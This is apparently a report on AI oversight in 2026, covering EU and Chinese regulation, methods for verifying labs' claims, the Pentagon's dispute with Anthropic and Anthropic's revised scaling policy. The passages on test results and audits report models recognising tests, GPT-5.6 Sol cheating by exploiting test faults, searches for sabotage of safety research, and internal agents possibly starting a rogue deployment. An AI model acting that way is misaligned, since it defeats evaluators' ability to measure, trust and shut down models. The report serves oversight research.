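Anthropic proposed in late May to let the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, use Mythos. ENISA did not get access until September, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), and it received Mythos 5 rather than the newer version 5.1. It got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of that model's release on 3 September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. No EU body is known to have tested either model before its release. The UK AI Security Institute, which has no legal power to demand a model, was among the first organisations outside the United States to test the original Mythos.

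Anthropic was keeping Mythos from almost everyone, while OpenAI's model was more widely available. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to look helpful while its rival was under criticism, so the difference in EU access doesn't show that only Anthropic distrusted Brussels. After Anthropic offered ENISA access, the talks turned to how the European side would keep the model secure, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. The US government then restricted foreign access. MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reported on 1 July that ENISA still had no access. Distrust may explain some of the delay in the first seven weeks, but the US restrictions and the security arrangements account for at least part of the delay in the following three months.

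The new powers may have helped, since the Commission had said it would use them to get Mythos if necessary. ENISA received the model less than six weeks after they took effect. However, Anthropic had made its offer two months before the powers took effect, and the Commission has not said whether legal pressure was decisive.

### How China approves a chatbot

China's rules on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. They require a security assessment and registration for any public service that could influence opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers most chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, runs the process roughly as follows:

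1. The company tests its own model. A technical standard published in February 2024 lists 31 risks, including subversive political content, discrimination and infringement of other people's rights.
2. It prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering those risks. In a sample, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
3. It also tests whether the model refuses the right questions. The model must refuse at least 95% of those it should not answer and no more than 5% of harmless ones.
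4. The company sends the results, its list of blocked keywords and details of its training data to the regulator's provincial office, which examines them and may question the model itself.
5. The national office makes the final decision and publishes the names of approved services.

Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but at first admitted only invited users. It opened the service to everyone five and a half months later, on 31 August, when several other Chinese companies also launched approved chatbots. Only 16 days of that wait came after the rules took effect, so companies had mostly been waiting for the government to decide what to require. Baidu may also have needed time to improve the product and find enough computing power.

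Approvals then became routine. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year. An app that simply uses an approved model can go through a lighter local procedure. But approval could still be slow and hard to predict: an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the *Financial Times* in July 2024 that its model had failed the first time for unclear reasons, and that the whole process took months. When Apple withheld Siri AI from the EU, it also said the assistant would not be available in China while it worked through local requirements.

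By design, the state does not trust companies to decide what a chatbot may say about politics. The tests make companies do more checking before launch than they otherwise might. But a chatbot that reliably avoids forbidden subjects could still be good at hacking, so a pass is poor evidence about the dangers that CAISI and the UK institute study.

### Support and control of Chinese labs

The Chinese government also helps the companies it watches. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes state-funded computing centres, government purchases of computing services and a 2025 law affirming the role of private business. It also lists ways officials can pressure a lab, including data rules, cybersecurity reviews, informal instructions and control over who gets computing power. The essay argues that a government with these tools has little need to take over a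 lab, and that a takeover might drive away the researchers who make the lab valuable.

Despite this help, the Chinese government does not fully trust the labs. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States because officials feared they might reveal confidential information or be detained by the Americans.

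Sources disagree about how closely Chinese labs work with the armed forces. *The Cairo Review* sees no evidence of deep involvement. A senior American official told Reuters in June 2025 that the lab DeepSeek was willingly helping China's military and intelligence services, but published no proof. The US government was trying to restrict Chinese access to American chips at the time, so it stood to benefit from the accusation.

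### Who can stop a release

| System | Who can stop a release | Evidence used | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and UK voluntary testing, to May 2026 | Only the lab | Tests the lab agrees to | None needed, because the testers give no orders |
| EU privacy law | A national data protection authority | The company's documents and answers | National courts |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission, usually after release | The company's documents and, if necessary, the Commission's own tests | EU courts |
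| China's registration system | The internet regulator, before public release | The company's own tests and officials' checks | Only through general administrative law |

European companies and their foreign competitors use their right to appeal. After the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024 over ChatGPT's handling of data, OpenAI said it would appeal. A Chinese company can in principle ask for an official review or sue, but the 2023 rules don't include their own appeal procedure. A lab that depends on the Chinese government for computing power and customers would also take a large risk by suing it.

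*Fable 5 & Mythos 5*, by the French advisory council Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, likened China's approach to an American executive order of June 2026 that asks labs for 30 days' early access to new models. The resemblance is limited because participation is voluntary under the American order, which does not create a licence. A lab may still find it hard to refuse a government that buys its products.

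Laws about public release also largely exclude internal deployment. China's rules exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The EU's AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. However, Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reported a Commission official's view that the Act could apply if a model escaped from a test and affected the EU market.

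## Methods for checking a lab's claims, 2020–2026

The European Commission has been able to demand access to an AI model since August 2026. Its findings would depend on whether its testers could only question the model or could also examine its internal workings, and on how long they had. Each kind of evidence also exposes something the lab wants to protect. The table draws on *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) and on the work on internal deployment by Charnock and colleagues.

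| What officials want to check | Evidence that would help | What the lab fears revealing |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Tests of a version without safeguards | The model's design, and a version that a dishonest tester could misuse |
| Strength of safeguards | Attempts to get past them, and records of how well the filters work | Weaknesses that attackers could exploit |
| Security of the weights | Security documents, staff interviews and mock attacks | Where its defences are thin |
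| Internal deployment | Usage records, access rules and incident reports | Its research strategy, and practices that regulators may dislike |
| Computing power used | Records of chips and training runs | The size and timing of its next model |

Evaluators also need to keep their questions secret, or a lab could train its model to pass.

### Testing through an interface

In the simplest kind of test, called black-box access, evaluators type questions into the model and read its answers. The lab may also switch off its filters and show the model's written reasoning. Labs have allowed such testing since at least 2023. If the model completes a dangerous task, the test proves that it can, but a failure doesn't prove that it can't, because a better question might have worked.

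Black-box testing reveals little about a model's design, but *Double Blind Evals* (2026) points out that the lab's servers receive the test questions in readable form. Labs promised British officials that they would not keep logs of the officials' tests, but the officials could not verify this.

Evaluators can supplement a test with written questions to the lab. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its test results for GPT-5 were not misleading. The answers were still OpenAI's own claims, but giving a false written answer is riskier for a company than saying nothing.

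### Looking inside the model

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues proposed three levels of access for evaluators. At AL1, evaluators see only the model's inputs and outputs and get minimal background information. At AL2, they can also train the model further on their own examples and see the probability it assigns to each possible next word. At AL3, they can observe and change the calculations inside the model, and the lab gives them detailed information about its training data, internal tests and safeguards.

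A tester who can see the probability a model assigns to each word can calculate directly how likely the model is to give a particular dangerous answer. Without those probabilities, a tester would need about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing an answer that the model gives once in 10,000 tries. Further training can uncover abilities that the model's refusals hide, which gives a better estimate of the worst the model could do.

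The same access also helps a spy, who can use the word probabilities to work out the model's size and parts of its design. AL3 access might even let an expert reconstruct some of the weights. A lab can reduce this danger by keeping the model on its own servers and having evaluators work on site or through a restricted interface. In January 2026, labs still often gave outsiders only black-box access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues thought AL1 might be enough for a minor update but recommended considering AL3 for a model far more capable than its predecessors.

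Evaluators also need time. The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most models, but the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In a week, evaluators can run existing tests, but they can rarely design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. A longer evaluation may delay the release, and if the lab keeps changing the model during that time, the results could apply to a version the public never uses.

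### Keeping both sides' secrets

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that keeps its contents encrypted, even from the computer's owner. An evaluation in one works roughly like this:

1. The lab and the evaluator agree on a program that will run the test, and both inspect it.
2. The enclave loads the program and issues a signed statement identifying it, so that both sides can check that nobody has swapped it for another.
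3. The lab sends in the model's weights and the evaluator sends in the questions, both through encrypted connections.
4. The program puts the questions to the model and sends out only what the two sides agreed to release.

OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes an early trial in which staff from UK AISI and Anthropic used OpenMined's software to test an open-source model as a stand-in for Anthropic's own. On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced the first such test of a leading company's private model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Singapore's AI safety institute and AVERI, an American auditing organisation, ran unpublished questions on the model without seeing its weights. Google could see neither the questions nor the answers.

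Flash-Lite is one of Google's smaller models, so the trial did not show that the method works for the largest ones. The enclaves were also in Google's own cloud, so the evaluators relied on the hardware to keep their questions from Google. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that such services usually depend on both a chip maker and a cloud company, and a government that distrusts either would have reason to distrust the result. Enclaves also suit fixed lists of questions better than weeks of exploration by experts who adapt as they learn.

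### Proving which model took the test

An official may also want proof that the lab submitted the same model it offers the public. The enclave can calculate a fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one of them, and sign it together with the test result. If the public service later produces the same fingerprint, users are getting the model that the evaluators tested.

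Parts of this system already exist. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that lets anyone check which versions of a model, its supporting software and its standing instructions Microsoft has approved. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that could also prove a lab ran particular tests at regular intervals during training.

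A zero-knowledge proof does the same job with mathematics instead of trusted hardware. It shows that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing what went into it, but it doesn't show that the test was a good one. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues expected that such tools would need to become much more efficient before anyone could rely on them for large models.

### Audits

An audit examines the company as well as its models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warned that evaluators may correctly find a lab's main product safe but never see a riskier model that its staff use. The paper proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) and gave very rough cost estimates for them.

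| Level | Length and cost | What it can detect | What it can miss | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Dangers that standard tests reveal | Any deliberate concealment | In use |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Careless practice and cherry-picked results | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
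| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Even fairly small secret training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

Many of the co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they stand to benefit from more auditing. But even the highest cost estimates are small compared with a frontier lab's spending, which suggests that access is a bigger obstacle than money.

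The closest thing to a company-wide audit so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a joint assessment of internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The four labs told METR privately how they used and monitored these models. METR asked whether AI agents inside the labs could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one but could not make it hard to shut down.

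Outside reviewers sometimes criticise a lab that has given them access. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on weak evidence from a staff survey. Anthropic still gave METR extensive access to its internal data that August.

Audits can also cover the security of a model's weights, which tests of its answers cannot measure. The research organisation RAND has defined five levels of protection for weights. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) wrote that no company had yet reached the third level, which would probably stop theft by criminal gangs and disloyal employees.

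### Counting chips

A lab could pass every test of the models it submits while secretly training another. Training a frontier model takes so many chips for so long that a government could look for the computing instead. Belfield suggested this sequence:

1. The government requires companies to report large data centres and planned training runs.
2. Auditors receive regular, anonymised reports on how heavily the data centres use their chips.
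3. The auditors send mathematical puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with undeclared work.
4. Inspectors visit to check that nobody has tampered with the chips and that the reports match what they find.

If 1% of the chips that a company reports as idle are secretly in use, an auditor who sends puzzles to 300 of the reported chips has a 95% chance of reaching at least one that is in use. The auditor learns only whether a chip is busy, so the method reveals little about the lab's research. But it can't detect undeclared chips, and it works less well if labs learn to train strong models with less computing power or spread the training across many sites. Brundage and colleagues considered full accounting for computing power technically difficult, and expected that auditors would take a lab's figures on trust in less thorough audits.

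### What a test result is worth

In this example with invented numbers, officials think there is a 20% chance that a model's safeguards are inadequate. Their test fails inadequate safeguards 80% of the time (its detection rate) and adequate ones 10% of the time (its false alarm rate).

Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would have inadequate safeguards, and the test would fail 160 of them. It would also fail 80 of the 800 with adequate safeguards. A model that fails therefore has a 67% chance (160 out of 240) of having inadequate safeguards. Of the 760 models that pass, 40 would have inadequate safeguards, so a pass lowers the chance to about 5%.

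This is Bayes' rule. If p is the chance before the test, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then

chance after a fail = pd / [pd + (1 − p)f]

chance after a pass = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

People who start from different values of p will reach different conclusions from the same result:

| | Before the test | After a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 5% | 1% | 30% |
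| Officials in the example | 20% | 5% | 67% |
| Sceptic | 50% | 18% | 89% |

If they all agree that a lab should release a model only when the chance of inadequate safeguards is below 10%, they would all hold the model back after a failing result. After a passing result, the optimist would release it and the sceptic would not, though neither would have made a mistake.

They may also disagree about the test. If the sceptic thinks it detects only 40% of inadequate safeguards, a pass lowers the sceptic's estimate of the chance that the safeguards are inadequate only from 50% to about 40%. Deeper access can help by raising the detection rate. At 95%, a pass would lower the estimate to about 5%. A second pass on the original test would do about as much, but only if the two tests had unrelated blind spots.

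Selective reporting makes a pass less informative. Suppose the lab ran three independent tests and showed officials only one that the model had passed. Inadequate safeguards would pass at least one of the three 49% of the time, so the sceptic's estimate of the probability that the safeguards are inadequate would fall only to 33% instead of 18%.

Nobody knows the detection rate for the rarest and most serious problems. When Souly and colleagues looked for models that sabotage safety research, an automated grader flagged some transcripts, but every one that staff reviewed was a false alarm. With no confirmed cases of sabotage, they could not estimate how often the grader would catch a real one.

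### When the model knows, or cheats

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the true detection rate is lower than it appears. In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36% of cases when it could reason before answering, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17%. UK AISI had imitated a real coding product so closely that models could barely tell the ordinary test tasks from genuine use, but they recognised the sabotage scenarios more easily.

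Counting how often a model mentions being tested may not show how often it detects tests. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned tests far less often than GPT-5.5 did when Apollo Research examined it. GPT-5.6 Sol may be worse at detecting tests, or it may detect them without mentioning them.

METR (2026) could not clearly measure GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities, even though OpenAI provided the final version, a version without safeguards and the model's full written reasoning. METR tried to estimate how long a software task the model could complete half the time, with length measured by the time a skilled person would need. But the model often cheated by exploiting faults in the tests. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR concluded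 that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, but this conclusion relied partly on scores that OpenAI had supplied.

### Who decides what the public learns

OpenAI also had the legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions based on private information. METR said the company's review had not changed its conclusions, but warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. For its review of four labs earlier in 2026, METR secured the right to publish without the companies approving the report as a whole. In return, it let each company remove its own private information or withdraw from the project without a public announcement. METR acknowledged leaving out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its conclusions. It also acknowledged that its need for good relations with the labs had influenced its judgments.

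From August to October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It interviewed staff and had data on training, computing power and unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions.

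Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. Models of AI races suggest that this worry is reasonable, but withholding the details also suits a company that wants to stay ahead. Under Brundage and colleagues' proposal, the company's board and, in some cases, regulators could at least read the full report.

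### Reporting on models used inside labs

Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. Before allowing wide internal use, Anthropic set aside 24 hours to test whether the model would misbehave.

Charnock and colleagues proposed that labs report on such models every 90 days, or sooner if their use changes significantly. The second condition matters, because a lab could start using a model like Mythos and announce it between two quarterly reports. They suggested starting with four questions that would reveal few secrets:

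- What worrying behaviour does the lab watch for, and what will it do if it sees some?
- How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of public models?
- What safeguards apply to internal models?
- What share of changes to the software that trains frontier models does a human expert review, and how?

California requires large labs to send the state confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, and New York will do the same from January 2027. California requires labs to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU's code of practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on how serious the incident is.

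Charnock and colleagues conceded that these reports would be hard for outsiders to verify, but argued that labs have little incentive to mislead because a written record could later be used against them. That deters a lab only if someone can eventually compare the record with the facts. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* therefore proposes that outside evaluators help produce the evidence. The evaluators would study a lab's internal incidents, whether its AI agents could do serious harm without anyone noticing, and how much AI is speeding up the lab's research.

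### Protecting incident reports

The experts who contributed to *AI Security Priorities* ranked better sharing of information about incidents and threats second in importance among AI security tasks, and secure enclaves and similar hardware protection fourth. Some of the paper's authors work for a company that sells security assessments to labs, but that company would gain more directly from the recommendation on auditing, which ranked seventh.

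Labs can share some information without revealing which lab it came from. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) lists secure multi-party computation among the available tools, and a simple version can count incidents across labs. Suppose three labs have had 4, 7 and 2 incidents. Each lab splits its number into three random pieces that add up to it, keeps one piece and sends one to each of the other labs. Each lab then adds the pieces it holds and publishes the sum. The three sums add up to 13, but no lab has revealed its own count.

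Revealing only the combined total offers limited privacy with so few frontier labs, since each lab can subtract its own number and learn the total for the other two. It does not stop a lab from entering a false number. Officials who want to prevent the next incident also need to know what happened, so someone must hold detailed reports.

A government office that collected incident reports from every lab would hold a list of weaknesses across the industry, which would attract thieves. Attackers already target evaluators. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later searched its public systems for weaknesses. It believed they had not reached any sensitive information. The office's own security would affect how much the labs were willing to tell it.

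## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, 2026

The Pentagon barred Anthropic's Claude models from its systems in March 2026, after the two sides disagreed over whether the company could forbid certain military uses. The Pentagon cited uncertainty about what Anthropic would do to future models. Audits and secure enclaves can help officials check how a lab's current model behaves, but they cannot show how the lab will change the next one. The two sides were still in court in late November.

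### What each side wanted

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute, drawing on both sides' emails and sworn statements. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon some uses that were off limits to ordinary customers, including offensive hacking, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human control. The Pentagon accepted both limits. It granted Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

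That autumn the two sides discussed offering Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, and officials asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Officials argued that the government, not a company, should decide how the armed forces fight within the law. They also worried that an AI company keeps shaping its product after the first sale, because it trains every new version and influences what that version will refuse to do. The military could keep an old version, but that version would soon be outdated. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Michael also cited an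 Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

Testing could not fully settle these doubts. In *Judge*, Huamani (2026) reported the government's argument that AI models are too vast and opaque to evaluate like hardware. Ordinary tests could miss a refusal that appeared only in one rare kind of operation, which could then surprise a commander relying on the model. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a milder version of this problem in 2025, when a commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's requests until Anthropic helped fix the problem. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s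 Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that military operations become less certain when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was partly technical. Amodei told Michael that Claude could not yet do such work reliably and that a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, the company thought existing law had not anticipated what AI can do. In 2021, for example, the Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator that its analysts had searched commercially bought phone location data on Americans without a warrant (Freedom Bunker, *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter*, 2026). They did so in only five investigations over two and a half years, but an AI model could make such searches easy enough to cover almost everyone.

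The company also denied that it could sabotage an operation. A deployed Claude model does not change, and Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or switch it off. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new version before deployment. The government offered the California court no evidence against this account. Dozens of researchers from OpenAI and Google told the court that current AI cannot safely handle fully autonomous killing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026).

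Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quoted a Pentagon spokesman who said in February that the department wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, nor weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was true, Anthropic's limits would have barely restricted the military, and Anthropic could have relied on the law with little risk. Their underlying disagreement was over who would decide doubtful cases.

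### From ultimatum to ban

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every AI contract. On 24 February he met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

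Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Government lawyers later conceded that this ban had no legal basis. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, yet on 4 March Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Within days of the signing, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude.

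The order of events suggests that the dispute began when the Pentagon changed the terms it wanted, not with distrust. The Pentagon had worked under both limits without complaint, and Lin found no mention of Anthropic being untrustworthy in the government's records until the talks became public in early 2026. Anthropic refused the new terms, and distrust grew as both sides aired their views in the press. Michael wrote in his own memo that the risk had been "potentially manageable" and became unacceptable during the negotiations, partly because Anthropic had grown "increasingly hostile" in public.

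### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had acted under two laws, and only the federal appeals court in Washington can review decisions under the newer one.

| | Section 3252 (2010) | Section 4713 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
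| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| First ruling | Blocked the designation on 26 March | Left the designation in force on 8 April |
| Later ruling | Struck it down on 27 August | Upheld it on 25 September, by two votes to one |

Lin's March injunction also blocked Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's order to contractors. In April the appeals court sided with the Pentagon after weighing financial harm to one company against the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026).

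In August, Lin ruled that the older law covers covert attacks, not a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. The government had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, which left "trust" as its only reason for singling out Anthropic. Her ruling did not affect the second designation, so Michael was correct when he said on 3 September that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk. The Washington Examiner reported his statement in *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

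The appeals court took "manipulate" to cover any supplier that shapes what its product will do, whatever its motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the majority relied on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was meant for deceptive or subversive acts. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* warned that the majority's broad reading could cover a software company merely because it can cut off customers who do not pay.

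The courts disagreed about the government's motive, and the wording of the two laws does not explain why. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, while the appeals court found that officials had excluded the company only because it refused a contract term. Both courts noted that the Pentagon kept negotiating after the criticism. The appeals court took this as a sign that the criticism had not caused the ban. Lin thought officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic and might then have quietly signed a deal.

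The timing does not show whether the Pentagon was responding to Anthropic's refusal or to its criticism of the Pentagon's demand, because Anthropic made both in the same statement. Hegseth's attempt to stop contractors from doing any business with the company supports Lin's view, since it went far beyond protecting military systems. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without any penalty, which supports the appeals court's view.

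On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

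### What the military stopped using

The military still used Anthropic's models in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Michael said in June that about two thirds of the move to other suppliers was complete. MeriTalk reported that OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini were the replacements on classified networks, and that Michael described the disruption as minimal. On 20 November, Michael said that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" or in its supply chain. His statement does not rule out other uses, such as the National Security Agency's use of Mythos in April.

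The military stopped using Claude for war work in stages after March, and as of November the ban had no end date. The effect on the military is hard to judge because outsiders have little evidence of how well the replacements work beyond the word of Michael, who wrote the memo that justified the ban. If he was right that switching caused little trouble, the Pentagon depended on Claude less than it implied in its arguments about Anthropic as an essential supplier.

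Civilian agencies stopped using Claude faster than the Pentagon did and were allowed to resume sooner. The Treasury, the State Department and others began to stop using it within days of Trump's order, and the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons told its teams to pause work that relied on it. The injunction four weeks later allowed agencies to resume but did not require them to. In its November prospectus, Anthropic described continuing work for federal, state and allied governments, including on cybersecurity and intelligence collection.

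The dispute also did not stop Anthropic from sharing safety information. The company briefed senior officials at several agencies on its Mythos model before letting anyone outside the company use it. There is no public evidence that the dispute delayed any of Anthropic's releases to ordinary customers.

Anthropic says the ban has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted it, worried about the ban, and one partner switched to a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. But the growth rates in The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO* imply that Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose about 3.6 times between the first and third quarters of 2026, to $16.8 billion. Revenue might have grown faster without the ban, and the injunction protected Anthropic from the broadest version of Hegseth's order.

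### The terms other labs accepted

OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks hours after Trump's order. It said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought the agreement allowed broad military use, including surveillance of Americans, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the deal's protections "safety theater". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said he was working with the Pentagon to add limits on surveillance.

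Google left the Pentagon's Project Maven after employees protested in 2018. It presumably now supplies Gemini to the Pentagon under "any lawful use" terms, because Hegseth's January order required those terms in every AI contract. Hegseth told Amodei in February that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns, so those suppliers may have been willing to accept his terms before he punished anyone for refusing them.

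The ban could still affect what labs ask for in future. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. A lab that fears this might hesitate to tell the Pentagon that its model is unfit for a task, which would harm safety even if the contract contained no restrictions. The risk is plausible, but so far no lab is publicly known to have dropped a limit because of the ban.

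### Why Anthropic narrowed its pledge to pause

On 24 February, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, Anthropic (2026) published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will handle dangerous models. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 commits Anthropic to delaying a dangerous model only while the company believes it has a "significant lead" over competitors.

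Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* linked the change to the Pentagon's threats, but the evidence for a direct link is weak. Amodei and the board had to approve the new policy, so Anthropic must have been working on it before the meeting with Hegseth. The Pentagon had demanded more freedom to use Claude, not faster development, so the revision did not meet its demand. Anthropic rejected that demand two days later.

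Competition better explains why Anthropic narrowed its safety pledge. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that commitments by one company made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reports the company's argument that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Under the new pledge, Anthropic's level of precaution depends on the size of its lead, as it does for developers in the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman.

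Government policy probably mattered indirectly. Firstpost quoted Anthropic's complaint that policy now favoured competitiveness and growth, and that safety had made little progress at the federal level. A law requiring every lab to pause under the same conditions would have removed the disadvantage of pausing alone. But the lack of such a law is not evidence that Anthropic and the government distrusted each other.

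Anthropic may also have had a less flattering motive, since a promise to pause becomes harder to keep as a company gets closer to having to pause. Its staff were using Mythos internally by about the time the policy changed, but that timing is evidence of such a motive only if the old policy would have required a pause. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, giving a personal view in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out that earlier versions of the policy had always warned that the company might drop key commitments if rivals did not make similar ones. The old pledge was therefore weaker than many people had assumed.

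Anthropic's narrower promise does not necessarily mean weaker safety practice. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also provides for risk reports and outside reviews, and in April the company withheld Mythos from public release. Such caution would be harder to maintain if Anthropic judged a model too dangerous to release while a rival was close behind, because version 3.0 would no longer commit the company to waiting.

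## Release decisions on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6, April to July 2026

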